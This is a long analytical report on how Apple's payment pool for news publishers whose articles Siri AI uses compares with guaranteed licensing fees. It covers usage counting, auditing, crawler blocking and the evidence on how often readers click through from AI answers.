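A newspaper's costs don't fall when an assistant uses fewer of its articles. If a paper pays a court reporter $80,000 a year and earns 10 cents per use, Siri AI has to use the court stories 800,000 times a year to cover the salary. If it uses them only 400,000 times, the paper is $40,000 short. A guaranteed fee of $80,000 would cover the salary, but Apple would pay 20 cents per use instead of the 10 cents it expected.

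Newspapers have always risked printing copies that nobody buys, but they could change the front page or the price when sales were weak. With Siri AI, Apple makes most of the decisions that affect how often articles are used. It designs the assistant, ranks the sources and counts the uses, and it could change how it does any of this partway through a contract unless the contract forbids it. If an update made Siri AI draw on two articles per answer instead of four, the number of paid uses could halve even if people asked just as many questions.

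The Next Web described guaranteed deals as floors and pointed out that pay per use has none.

In January 2025 Apple suspended its AI summaries of news notifications after publishers complained that some were false, and it brought them back six months later with a warning about accuracy. If Apple had been paying for each summary, the publishers would have lost that income for six months, and they would have had a financial reason not to complain.

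Max Tani of Semafor raised a similar worry about Apple News+ in May 2024, writing that the service encouraged people to subscribe through Apple instead of directly and was influencing publishers' editorial decisions. In a passage excerpted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*, Tani also warned that Apple could one day change its mind, as Facebook had.

A set rate per use could give Apple a reason to avoid its own partners, because it would save money whenever Siri AI answered from a free page instead. A fixed pool or a guaranteed fee removes this incentive, since Apple spends the same amount whichever pages Siri AI uses. There is no evidence that Apple steers answers away from its partners, and worse answers might lose Apple more money than it saved.

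News Corp is the clearest example of a publisher that has done well from negotiated deals. Its agreement with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years, and it also licenses to Meta. Thomson told investors that they would "be able to see the impact in our accounts over the next few years", according to CEOInterviews' *Robert Thomson on AI partnerships*. AdNews' *News Corp posts record results as its pursues 'pilferers'* (2026) reported that extra licensing revenue and the World Cup helped lift revenue at its News Media unit by 5% to $574 million in the June quarter of 2026. Thomson could hardly have been as confident about income that depended on Apple's ranking software.

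A buyer that guarantees a fee takes on more risk, so it will usually offer less. A publisher that expects to earn $100,000 from use might have to accept a guaranteed $70,000. The protection also ends with the contract. If an AI company has found that it rarely uses a newspaper's work, it will probably offer less at renewal.

Many small publishers probably don't have this choice, because AI companies are unlikely to offer them a guaranteed fee.

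A minimum payment, with usage-based fees above it, would protect a small paper in its worst years, but Apple might then have to set a separate minimum for each paper.

### The fear of feeding a substitute

One argument for refusing any deal is that a licence could help an AI company replace the publisher's own site. A reader who gets a good answer from Siri AI about why the council closed the library has less reason to open the local paper.

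Ground News' *The year AI companies pay for the value of publishing*, a Nieman Lab essay from December 2025, called AI search "mostly extractive" because bots take material from websites and answer questions "inside a box that users never leave". It also predicted that one AI search company would begin a fair exchange with publishers in 2026. The essay therefore objected to the current terms, and better terms could resolve that objection.

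Publishers that depend on subscriptions have the most to lose. The New York Times earned $421.3 million from digital subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, more than half its revenue, according to *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines* (Katz, 2026). Each digital subscriber brings in about $10 a month. At a hypothetical 10 cents per use, Siri AI would have to use the paper's articles about 1,200 times a year to replace the revenue from one cancelled subscription.

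The Times has not suffered this kind of loss overall so far. It added about 420,000 digital subscribers that quarter, although Kopit Levien still faced several questions about the risk from AI. Its growth shows that a strong publisher can do well while fighting AI companies in court, but it is poor evidence of how a regional paper that readers find mainly through search would do.

Thomson is more dismissive of the threat. He has said that AI "synthesizes generic content", whereas News Corp has contemporary material that is "only accessed if AI companies pay us", according to CEOInterviews' *Robert Thomson on AI impact on media*. The first point applies better to a model relying on its training data than to Siri AI, which can look up this morning's articles. The second is hard to reconcile with his warning a few months later that other firms were illegally scraping the company's content, reported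 in TheWrap's *News Corp. Negotiating More AI Deals as It Touts Content Value*.

The main weakness of refusal is that Siri AI can still answer from someone else's article, leaving the publisher that refused with neither the visit nor the payment. Even an exclusive investigation offers limited protection, because other sites often summarise it within hours.

The replacement may also be worse. When Scire asked Siri AI for the day's top news, one of its two links went to a roundup from a site called DailyAI. When she asked about the weekend's news, it linked to a press release about a supply-chain index. She tried only a few questions on the day of Apple's announcement, so her test is weak evidence of Siri AI's usual choices, but it does show that the assistant will answer without a major newspaper.

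According to the summary in Briefly's *APIs for news*, another Nieman Lab essay argues that journalists have a duty to provide reporting through AI, because audiences increasingly look for it there and blocking AI risks leaving it to marketers and people who spread misinformation. This argument is persuasive for a public broadcaster but weaker for a newspaper that pays its reporters out of subscriptions, because the paper can't inform anyone if it closes.

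### How one cheap licence affects other publishers

Publishers also have reason to care about the deals their competitors sign. If ten of them can report an election result equally well, Apple needs only one. Nine could hold out for $1 million each, and the tenth could undercut them by accepting $50,000. Each publisher therefore has a reason to sign, even if all ten would earn more by holding out together.

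The Associated Press, the BBC and CNN have already signed, so it is probably too late for publishers of ordinary national and international news to succeed with this kind of pressure. A publisher with exclusive reporting is in a better position.

Guaranteed fees could also become the exception if other AI companies copy Apple's terms, as The Next Web argued.

Kopit Levien set out the Times's conditions in September. "They have to pay us," she said of AI companies (Katz, 2026, *New York Times CEO Warns AI Companies*). She wanted any agreement to require the paper's permission, give it control over how its journalism is used, and provide compensation it considers fair and sustainable. These conditions don't rule out pay per use, but a payment that could fall to almost nothing would be hard to call sustainable.

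Cheap licences might also weaken other publishers' legal claims. An AI company could cite these licences in court as evidence that using an article does little financial harm. But the same contracts also help publishers by showing that companies pay for this kind of use. The effect would probably depend on the price, and Apple's prices are secret.

A publisher that expects favourable court rulings has a reason to wait before signing a multiyear deal. According to *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026), material unsealed in the Times's case against OpenAI could lead to more lawsuits and strengthen publishers' position in licensing talks. Waiting is also risky, because a defeat for the Times could lower the price of a licence. Briefly's summary describes the legal challenges to AI training as tenuous. If Apple's partners really can leave if the money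 is disappointing, as India Today reported, they give up less by signing now.

Only a few publishers can realistically sue. *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増* (久遠, 2026) reported that the Times's spending on generative AI litigation rose to $3.8 million in the third quarter. That is less than 1% of the paper's digital subscription revenue for the quarter, but it could exceed a small newspaper's annual budget. Small publishers can wait for the result and benefit from a victory without paying for it, but waiting brings them no income.

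### Blocking crawlers by default

In May 2026 Dow Jones, the News Corp division that publishes The Wall Street Journal, began disallowing all bots by default on its consumer news sites. Deck (2026) reported the change on 24 November in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*. Dow Jones now uses robots.txt to list the bots it accepts, rather than those it disallows. The Journal's list has more than 60 entries, including search engines' crawlers and three scrapers operated by OpenAI, which has a licence.

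Nolly Evans, Dow Jones's chief development officer, said the policy shows other companies "that they must negotiate and partner directly with us". The Journal is therefore using the block to sell licences. Evans also complained of "astronomical growth in bot traffic" as fewer people reach news sites.

Known Agents, a company that tracks bots, examined 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites and found that only about 2% disallow all bots by default. Many of those sites belong to News Corp, including The Times and The Sun in Britain and The Australian. The group also includes Reuters and The Register. By June, Reuters and Time had both begun blocking AI bots and admitting only approved crawlers, according to *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026).

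A general rule in robots.txt that blocks all bots may not block Apple's crawler, Applebot. Applebot falls back on a site's rules for Google's crawler, so if Apple applies its policy literally, a publisher that allows Google's crawler by name would also let Applebot in, despite the general rule. The publisher can avoid this risk by naming Applebot in the file.

Other companies' bots may ignore robots.txt. This happened to Bay City News, a local newsroom in California, which then found a way to block them (Nakashima, 2026, *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign*). People Inc. also refuses connections instead of relying on robots.txt. Deck reported that the number of bots People Inc. blocked rose from 2,000 to more than 30,000 after it began doing this by default at the start of 2026.

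Cloudflare's plan to block crawlers by default could matter more for small publishers, who may have nobody to maintain such a list. The Next Web described the plan's September deadline as a choice for AI crawler operators between paying publishers and being blocked. The plan covered only sites new to Cloudflare, so existing customers would still have to turn on blocking themselves. A new customer that leaves the default on could lose visibility in Apple's search results without realising why.

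Blocking AI bots may soon take less work. According to CNA's *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* (2026), large AI companies promised in October to honour a single standard instruction instead of requiring publishers to write a separate command for every bot. Judging by the headline, the promise covers only some scraping. It also depends on the companies keeping their word.

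### Publishers that license and resist at the same time

Some publishers have only sued. Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable, took OpenAI to court in April 2025 over the use of its copyrighted work. But many publishers license to some AI companies while suing or blocking others:

| Publisher | Licenses to | How it resists other companies |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI, Meta | Threatens lawsuits; disallows unapproved bots on many of its sites |
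| The New York Times | Amazon | Is suing OpenAI and Microsoft |
| The Atlantic | OpenAI, Apple | Admits only bots that come with a licence or bring significant traffic |
| People Inc. | Apple and others | Blocks more than 30,000 bots |

Thomson calls this approach "wooing and suing", according to PPC Land. It makes commercial sense, because a company has little reason to pay for articles it can take for free. A licence can also help pay for a lawsuit. Amazon reportedly pays the Times $20 million to $25 million a year, while the paper's AI litigation would cost about $15 million a year at the third quarter's rate.

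The Atlantic and People Inc. block bots by default and still accepted Apple's terms, and News Corp could do the same. On 5 August, a week before the Journal reported Apple's talks, Thomson said News Corp was in "advanced discussions" with several other companies he considered honourable, according to Katz (2026), in *News Corp CEO Warns of ‘Slimy Sea of AI Slop’*. Apple could be one of them, but that is only a guess. Thomson also warned that customers of the AI companies he accuses of stealing could be caught up in News Corp's legal campaign.

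## What a payment pool would earn a publisher compared with a guaranteed fee

To predict its income from Apple's payment pool, a publisher needs to know how much money is in the pool and how often Siri AI uses each partner's work. Apple has disclosed neither, but made-up numbers can show how the calculation works.

### Three payment formulas

Suppose Siri AI uses a publisher's articles u times in a year. Apple could pay for them in three ways:

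- With a guaranteed fee, Apple pays F, whatever u turns out to be.
- With a fixed rate, Apple pays an agreed amount r for each use, or r × u in total.
- With a pool, Apple sets aside a sum P for all its partners and divides it by share of use. If U is the number of uses of all partners' articles together, the publisher earns P × u / U.

In a pool, each use earns P / U. Apple fixes P beforehand, so the payment per use falls as total use grows.

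The Journal's August report fits either a fixed rate or a pool, while the November account in The Information fits a pool best.

The table compares the three formulas for an imaginary publisher that accounts for 20 million of 1 billion uses. The terms are set so that each formula pays it $667,000 at the start.

| What changes | Guaranteed fee | Fixed rate | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $667,000 | $667,000 | $667,000 |
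| Everyone's use doubles | $667,000 | $1.33 million | $667,000 |
| Everyone's use halves | $667,000 | $333,000 | $667,000 |
| Only this publisher's use doubles | $667,000 | $1.33 million | $1.31 million |
| Only this publisher's use halves | $667,000 | $333,000 | $337,000 |
| New partners add 250 million uses | $667,000 | $667,000 | $533,000 |

If Apple pays out the whole pool every year, its partners in effect receive a guaranteed fee as a group and compete for shares of it.

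In the last row, new partners increase U by a quarter, so the publisher loses a fifth of its income even though its articles are as useful as before. It could lose even more if Siri AI also replaced some of its articles with the newcomers'. A newcomer would leave the publisher's income unchanged only in special cases, for example if all the newcomer's uses replaced uses of another partner's articles.

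### A worked example

This hypothetical example assumes that the $100 million Macworld reported as the pool's budget covers three years. The three-year period and all the usage figures below are guesses.

Apple would pay out $33.3 million a year. A publisher with a 2% share would earn about $667,000. If the 21 publishers Apple named split the money equally, each would get about $1.6 million, but the shares will surely be very unequal. A small newspaper that accounted for one use in 10,000 would get about $3,300 a year, which might be less than a lawyer would charge to review the contract.

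The pool would pay 3.3 cents per use if there were 1 billion uses a year, and 0.33 cents if there were 10 billion. The publisher with a 2% share would earn $667,000 either way, although Siri AI would use its articles 20 million times in the first case and 200 million times in the second.

A billion uses a year is about 2.7 million a day, or 900,000 answers a day if each draws on three partner articles. Apple hasn't said how many news questions people ask, but 900,000 a day seems modest for an assistant on so many iPhones. The lower rate may therefore be more realistic in the long run.

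Even 0.33 cents would not be especially low for this market. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) describes a guide from Prebid, an advertising technology organisation, in which payments start at a tenth of a cent. At that price, 20 million uses would earn $20,000.

### How the pool compares with known fees

Amazon pays The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Seals $20 Million AI Deal With Amazon*. To earn as much from the hypothetical pool, a publisher would need 60% to 75% of all uses. No publisher is likely to come close when the other partners include the Associated Press, the BBC and CNN.

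Quartz calculated that News Corp's deal with OpenAI averages about $50 million a year. That is more than the pool would pay all publishers combined.

People Inc. is a more direct comparison because it is one of Apple's partners. It receives at least $16 million a year from OpenAI, according to Digital Content Next, a trade association for online publishers. It would need almost half of the pool to earn the same from Apple.

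Dividing the fee by the pool (F / P) gives the share of use at which a publisher would earn the same under either scheme. The table shows this break-even share for the three-year budget and for a larger one in which Apple spends $100 million every year.

| Guaranteed fee | Yearly amount | Share of a $33.3 million pool | Share of a $100 million pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to People Inc. | At least $16 million | 48% | 16% |
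| Amazon to The New York Times | $20–25 million | 60–75% | 20–25% |
| OpenAI to News Corp | About $50 million | 150% | 50% |

If the pool were $100 million a year, the publisher with a 2% share would earn $2 million. Publishers would earn 10 cents per use at 1 billion total uses and 1 cent at 10 billion. These amounts are three times those in the first example, but the largest publishers would still earn far less from Apple than these guaranteed fees.

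The Journal's phrase "nine-figure" could describe a much larger pool, up to $999 million. Apple would have to spend that much every year for a 2% share to be worth about $20 million annually, the low end of what Amazon pays the Times.

These fees buy different rights from those the pool would pay for, so comparing the amounts alone makes the pool look worse than it is. Amazon can use Times articles for summaries and short excerpts across its products, including the Alexa voice assistant, and train its models on them, according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025). The deal also covers the paper's recipes and its sports site, The Athletic. Apple has described only the use of reporting in Siri AI's answers.

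Nobody outside the two companies knows how much of Amazon's fee is for training. If it were half, the rest would be $10 million to $12.5 million a year, still 30% to 38% of the smaller pool. The difference in rights probably explains some of the gap between the fees and a typical share of the pool, but not most of it.

Apple's 2023 proposals suggest that it was willing to pay more for training rights. If the $50 million minimum that MacRumors relayed was for each publisher, a single deal would have cost Apple at least half as much as the entire $100 million pool.

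The best-known fees are also a poor guide to what most publishers give up by joining a pool. Rijo notes that direct deals go mostly to the largest groups. F is zero for a regional newspaper with no offer from OpenAI or Amazon.

### What might count as a use

All the formulas depend on u, which Apple hasn't defined. Apple could count a use when Siri AI fetches a page, when it passes the page's text to the model, when its answer links to the page, or when a user taps the link.

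Suppose a user asks why the town council closed the library, and Siri AI fetches three partner articles:

- a report by the local paper, whose reporter attended the meeting
- a news agency's rewrite of that report
- a national magazine's feature on library closures

Siri AI passes the local report and the rewrite to the model. The finished answer links to the rewrite and the feature, and the user taps the link to the feature. If this answer is worth 6 cents and Apple divides the money equally among the uses, the publishers earn:

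| What counts as a use | Local paper | News agency | Magazine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching the page | 2 cents | 2 cents | 2 cents |
| Passing its text to the model | 3 cents | 3 cents | 0 |
| Linking to it | 0 | 3 cents | 3 cents |
| A tap on the link | 0 | 0 | 6 cents |

The local paper did the reporting that made the answer possible, but it earns nothing under two of the four rules. The magazine earns the most under the last rule even though the model never received its text. If the user had read the answer without tapping anything, no publisher would have earned anything under a rule based on taps.

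This example is deliberately awkward, but an assistant can link to a page that had no influence on the answer. Rijo (2026), in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*, reports that Google's help pages for its own payment scheme account for this case. Google pays only if a page contributes significantly while the model is writing, and pays nothing for pages that merely confirm a fact or for links it adds afterwards.

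Apple's partners would have earned very little from payments based on links in the test Scire ran on the day of the announcement. Siri AI gave her seven links in answer to three questions, and only one led to a partner's article, on Yahoo's site. For news around Boston, it linked to the homepages of The Boston Globe and two local television stations, none on Apple's list. It gave no links for what it called the weekend's top three stories. Apple may not have finished adding its partners' articles by then, so later results could be better.

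At a fixed rate of 2 cents per use, the library answer would cost Apple 6 cents if each fetched page counted as a use and 2 cents if only taps counted, so Apple would save money by choosing a narrow definition. With a pool, Apple would pay the same total under either definition, and the choice would affect only how publishers split the money.

Apple also has to decide whether an answer that draws on eight articles counts as eight uses or one use split eight ways. Perplexity, an AI search company, faced the same problem when it began sharing advertising revenue with publishers in 2024. According to Digiday's *How Perplexity calculates publishers’ share of ad revenue*, when an ad appears beside an answer, Perplexity pays a publisher a percentage of the ad's revenue for each of its pages that the answer cites, so two cited pages earn twice as much as one. Perplexity limits the total for any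 one answer, and two publishing executives put the limit at 25%.

If an ad brought in $1 and the rate were 10% per page, one cited page would earn 10 cents and two would earn a total of 20 cents. Three would earn 30 cents, which is over the 25-cent limit, so each would get about 8.3 cents if Perplexity reduces them equally. The limit caps what Perplexity pays when an answer cites many sources, but a publisher's payment can fall because the answer also cites other publishers.

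### Dividing credit by contribution

Counting treats every page as equally valuable once it qualifies. A fairer method might ask how much each article improved the answer.

The simplest test is to remove one article, run the model again and see whether the answer gets worse. Suppose all three library articles now reach the model. The explanation of why the council closed the library is worth 4 cents and appears in both the local report and the agency's rewrite. Background on other closures is worth 2 cents and appears only in the magazine article. Removing the magazine article lowers the answer's value by 2 cents. Removing either the local report or the rewrite doesn't lower it, because the other still has the explanation. Under this test, the magazine would therefore earn 2 cents, and no one would earn the 4 cents for the explanation.

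The Shapley value, a standard method in game theory proposed by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley in 1953, avoids this. The method adds the articles one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one improves the answer when added. The local report adds 4 cents when it comes before the rewrite and nothing when it comes after. Each happens in half of the six possible orders, so the local report gets 2 cents. The agency and the magazine also get 2 cents each, and the payments add up to the full 6 cents.

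The method is expensive because the model must be run on every combination of articles. Three articles have eight combinations, counting the one with no articles, and ten have 1,024. Running the model that often for every question would cost far more than a few cents. A company could instead test a small random sample of answers and use the averages to set payments. Someone would also have to judge how much an improvement in an answer is worth.

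The Shapley value measures what a page adds to an answer, regardless of what its publisher spent or discovered. Even a perfect calculation would therefore pay the news agency as much as the local paper whose story the agency rewrote. Apple would need a separate rule to reward original reporting.

The Internet Licensing Collective, which sells AI companies access to many publishers' work under one licence, has run into the same difficulty. Its co-founder, Doug Leeds, compared it to Spotify, except that "a song is a song is a song, and content is very different" (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). The collective had to work out its own rules with its publishers.

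### Checking Apple's count

A publisher can audit pay per use only if it can see the count, as The Next Web pointed out. In a pool, it needs to see more than its own count. If its payment drops from $667,000 to $533,000, it can't tell from the payment alone whether Siri AI used other partners' articles more or Apple missed some of the publisher's uses.

To check a payment from a pool, a publisher would need at least:

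- a definition of a use in the contract, including who gets the credit for a republished article
- a regular count of its own uses, broken down by article
- the total for all partners, and the amount Apple paid out
- notice of any change in how Apple counts
- the right to have an independent auditor examine the underlying records

The total matters most and may be the hardest figure to get, because other partners could object to Apple revealing how they perform. Apple could publish the total without naming any partner, which would be enough to check the division.

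A publisher could do some checking without Apple's help by asking Siri AI a few hundred questions that only its own articles answer, then seeing whether the next statement includes the extra uses. This would work best for a local paper, whose normal count is small enough for a few hundred extra uses to be noticeable. It would catch gross undercounting but not an error of a few percent.

Apple has promised not to keep users' requests on its model servers, which makes a full audit harder because there may be no record of an answer to inspect. Apple may store web searches, so an auditor might find it easier to confirm which pages Siri AI fetched than which ones shaped its answers. This favors a simple definition of a use, such as counting each page fetched, even if a more sophisticated one would be fairer.

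Publishers can't currently rely on Apple's click data either. Apple gave them no report of clicks when it released Siri AI in September, according to *Apple ships Siri AI today but not in the EU or China* (Rijo, 2026).

Publishers in Google's pay-per-value AI licensing program see a monthly earnings figure and some history, but no detailed explanation of how Google calculated the figure, according to *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026). The payments vary from month to month, and some recipients don't know why.

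Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026) says that the company's marketplace for licensed content gives publishers reports on how AI products use their work. That is better than a single figure, but the buyer's platform still produces the reports. A column in AdExchanger argues for independent settlement, in which a neutral party would verify what each platform owes. This seems sensible for a pool, because a larger share for one publisher leaves less for the others, and all of them have to trust the same count.

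### What similar schemes have paid

Apple already pays publishers by use in Apple News+. AdExchanger explains that Apple uses its own formula to share subscription revenue according to how long readers spend with each publisher's articles. In the terms above, u is reading time and P grows with the number of subscribers. Siri AI's reported pool has no such link to revenue.

Apple doesn't publish what it pays each Apple News+ publisher. MacRumors noted that some publishers that left were unhappy with the terms, but People Inc.'s licensing revenue grew 24% in one quarter, partly because of Apple News, according to Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal*.

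Besides their share of the subscription pool, publishers keep all the revenue from advertising they sell in Apple News, Apple says. The company has announced nothing similar for Siri AI's answers.

People Inc.'s more recent results suggest that the Siri AI pool might matter little to a large group. Rijo (2026) reported in November, in *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions*, that the company's licensing revenue rose 49% to $52.7 million. That total includes much more than Apple News and appears to cover a single quarter. A 2% share of the hypothetical pool would add about $167,000 a quarter, or 0.3%.

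#### Google

The most informative precedent is Google's AI contribution pilot, because some of its payments have become public. It covers AI answers in Google's search engine and its Gemini app, and it pays about 100 publishers. Rijo relays these figures from The Information:

| Participant | Reported earnings |
|---|---|
| One publisher that joined early | More than $1 million a year |
| One later entrant | About $50,000 to $60,000 so far |
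| Several smaller sites | Less than $1,000 over several months |

Several small and midsize sites received payments worth less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue. Sites with devoted readers in niches such as anime and gaming tended to earn more. This is mildly encouraging for local papers, which also cover subjects few others do, but people probably ask fewer questions about a town council than about a popular game.

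Google's pilot pays only for pages Google considers significant to an answer, and it isn't known to be a pool. Apple may be more generous, since it chose its partners and announced them publicly. But the spread from under $1,000 to over $1 million suggests that an average would be a poor guide to what any one publisher will earn. Several larger publishers have declined to join Google's scheme, hoping for a better offer.

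#### Perplexity

Perplexity has tried two versions of revenue sharing. The first depended on advertising, and publishing executives told Digiday that they didn't expect much money from it soon. Perplexity later stopped accepting new advertisers (MediaPost, *Perplexity Stops Accepting New Advertisers*), which cut off the most likely source of growth.

In August 2025 Perplexity announced a $42.5 million pool connected to Comet Plus, a subscription for users of its web browser. Publishers would receive 80% of the subscription revenue, but the product would need many users for the payments to be meaningful, according to Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025). Digiday's *How Perplexity's new revenue model works* describes three kinds of use that Perplexity counts: people's visits to a publisher's site through the browser, citations in search answers, and its assistant's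 use of articles to complete tasks. The company indicated that these don't all count equally but did not disclose the weights.

Comet Plus costs $5 a month, of which $4 goes to publishers. Filling the pool from Comet Plus alone would take about 885,000 people subscribing for a full year. Perplexity also put money from its more expensive subscriptions into the pool, so it would need fewer Comet Plus subscribers than that. Jessica Chan, who runs Perplexity's publisher partnerships, said publishers could earn "millions". She wouldn't disclose what they had earned from the earlier scheme, except that it was "not a humongous number yet".

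Apple's pool should be more dependable than Perplexity's, since Apple can easily afford $100 million whether or not Siri AI earns anything.

#### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft's marketplace lets publishers set their own licensing terms and pays them for what it calls "delivered value". The Associated Press, Condé Nast, Hearst, People Inc. and USA TODAY Co., all Apple partners, helped design it, so they had experience of usage-based licensing before they signed with Apple. Their decision to sign is modest evidence in favour of the approach, though they may have seen little to lose.

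Microsoft hasn't published any payment figures. Jon Roberts, People Inc.'s chief innovation officer, described a boom in companies that claim they will sell publishers' content but "not yet a boom in the money", according to Digiday's *People Inc.’s Jon Roberts on the AI licensing boom*. Roberts was talking about AI marketplaces in general, but People Inc. joined Microsoft's early.

Amazon has licensed content from more than 200 publishers for Alexa+, its AI assistant, Digiday reported. They include Condé Nast, Hearst, The Washington Post and USA Today, all of which are now also in Apple's programme. Alexa+ is probably the closest product to Siri AI, so these contracts would be a good comparison if their terms were public. Amazon pays the Times a set annual sum, and it is unclear whether it pays any of the others based on use. Publishers Weekly relayed a report that Amazon was also planning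 its own marketplace.

Publishers tend to combine their AI income, so their accounts don't show how a payment pool compares with a guaranteed fee. USA TODAY Co. reported "notable" revenue from AI licensing for the first time in early 2026 but gave no exact amount, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing*. Some of that revenue came from its deal with Meta. Investors won't be able to tell how much comes from Apple unless the company starts to report its AI income by partner.

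#### A pool that grows

The Internet Licensing Collective offers publishers a pool without a fixed size. Yahoo, its first customer, pays a blanket fee for its AI search engine, Scout, and the collective divides the money according to use. Yahoo's fee depends on revenue, so P can rise with U. If use and revenue both doubled, the payment per use would stay roughly the same instead of falling by half. WAN-IFRA (2026), the world association of news publishers, reported that the collective, then called RSL, keeps part of the money to cover its costs.

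Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, estimated that collective licences could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue, Guaglione reported. The estimate comes from an economic model rather than contracts, and the small payments so far make it look very optimistic.

Apple would find it hard to copy this arrangement today because Siri AI comes free with the device. But Apple plans to charge for heavier use, and publishers could ask for a percentage of that revenue when they renew their contracts.

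## Whether Siri AI's answers send readers to publishers

Apple has promised source links in Siri AI's answers, but a publisher gains a reader only if the answer links to its reporting and the user taps the link. An early test found problems with the links, and studies of similar products suggest that few people will tap them.

### Whether answers have links, and where the links lead

Scire put three questions to Siri AI on 30 November, the day of Apple's announcement. She thought it answered "reasonably well" but was much less impressed by its links:

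| Question | Stories in the answer | Where the links led |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's top news | The end of the hurricane season; an Amazon conference; failed talks on a unity government in Israel; a White House statement on Nvidia exports; reports that Kim Jong Un will visit China | A USA TODAY Co. page on Yahoo News; a roundup from DailyAI |
| The weekend's news | The seizure of United Fidelity Bank; Iranian threats to US data centres; Spain's shift to the right; two lesser items | The Profiler, a South African news site; a press release about a supply-chain index |
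| News around Boston | Local news | The homepages of The Boston Globe and the local CBS and NBC stations |

Siri AI almost certainly had to retrieve a page about that weekend's bank seizure to report it. This answer fell short of Apple's promise because it gave no link for that story or the other two main ones.

USA TODAY Co. was the only partner whose work got a link, and it would have to share the benefit of any visit with Yahoo. Judging by its address, the linked page was a live feed of Florida news, and The Profiler's page was a daily roundup. None of the seven links seems to have led to a full report on a single story by the newsroom that covered it.

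GeekRadar's *Apple signs news publishers for Siri AI* (2026) pointed out that a homepage is a good place to discover the next big story. It is much less useful for checking a detail in Siri AI's answer, because readers have to find the article themselves. The Boston Globe still gets a visit, but the reader may give up before reaching the report.

Users can't see which pages Siri AI gave the model, so an outside tester can't be certain a link leads to the reporting behind an answer. The tester can only check whether the linked page contains the facts in the answer.

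Apple gave no dates for adding each publisher's articles to Siri AI. The Associated Press said its news was already available, but none of the links led to it. GeekRadar's follow-up the next day relied on Scire's results, and nobody appears to have published a larger test since. Several hundred questions asked over a few weeks would show much more reliably how often Siri AI links to its partners than three questions on one day.

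### How often people click when AI answers the question

The most closely studied comparable product is Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear on many of its search pages. The best evidence comes from *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), a randomised experiment in which 1,065 people in the US installed a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension hid the overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of this group and the control group noticed no change or weren't sure.

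On searches that would normally produce an overview, people made 0.61 clicks to outside websites per search when the extension hid the overview and 0.38 when Google showed it. The overviews reduced clicks by about 38% and raised the share of searches with no click to an outside website from 54% to 72%. In a later summary with slightly revised figures, Agarwal and Sen reported that links inside the overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks. They also found no evidence for Google's claim that the remaining visits were of higher quality.

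Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in 2025, examined ordinary browsing by 900 US adults. They made 68,879 different Google searches in March of that year, and 18% produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

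Pew didn't assign people to see summaries, so some of the difference could come from the kinds of questions that produce them. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) accounted for the length and form of each query and for individual users' habits in a follow-up analysis, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. The difference remained, though they don't claim that the summaries caused it. Pew also had to rerun the March searches in April to see which produced summaries, and Google may have shown something different the first time.

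A widely reported figure of 58% comes from Ahrefs, a marketing-software company. Law (2026), in *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%*, used 300,000 search terms, half of which produced an overview in December 2025. He compared how often desktop users clicked on the top result in that month and in December 2023, before the overviews existed:

| Search terms | December 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
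| With an overview by 2025 | 7.3% | 1.6% |
| Without an overview | 7.6% | 3.9% |

Law assumed that without overviews, the click rate in the first group would have fallen by the same proportion as in the second, to about 3.7%. The actual rate was 58% below that. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption, because clicks nearly halved even on searches without an overview. If whatever caused that decline affected the two groups differently, the estimate is wrong.

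*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) found a much smaller effect on Wikipedia. The study compared about 500,000 English articles with the same articles in German and French. Google had introduced overviews in the US but not yet in the European countries where most readers of the German and French editions live. Search visits to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others, or roughly 100 million visits a month.

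The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Agarwal and Sen measured only searches that produced an overview, while the Wikipedia figure averages over all search traffic. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's readers are in the US, and Google showed overviews for only some of their searches.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also cite earlier research in which news aggregators helped publishers. When Google News became unavailable in Spain, for example, Spanish publishers lost visits. But Google News mainly sent people to articles, whereas Siri AI is supposed to answer their questions directly.

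### What AI assistants send to news sites

*Axios says AI is breaking the link economy* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that generative AI supplied an average of 0.4% of visits to 50 of the largest US news sites. Visits from search to the same sites had fallen 42% since July 2024, so AI referrals replaced very little of the loss.

Other data also show that AI referrals are growing from a tiny base. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026), which covers the publishers that use its analytics, found that ChatGPT's referrals more than tripled in a year, but chatbots still brought less than 1% of page views. In November, an updated industry report again found that AI referrals had grown but remained a small share of traffic, according to *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026).

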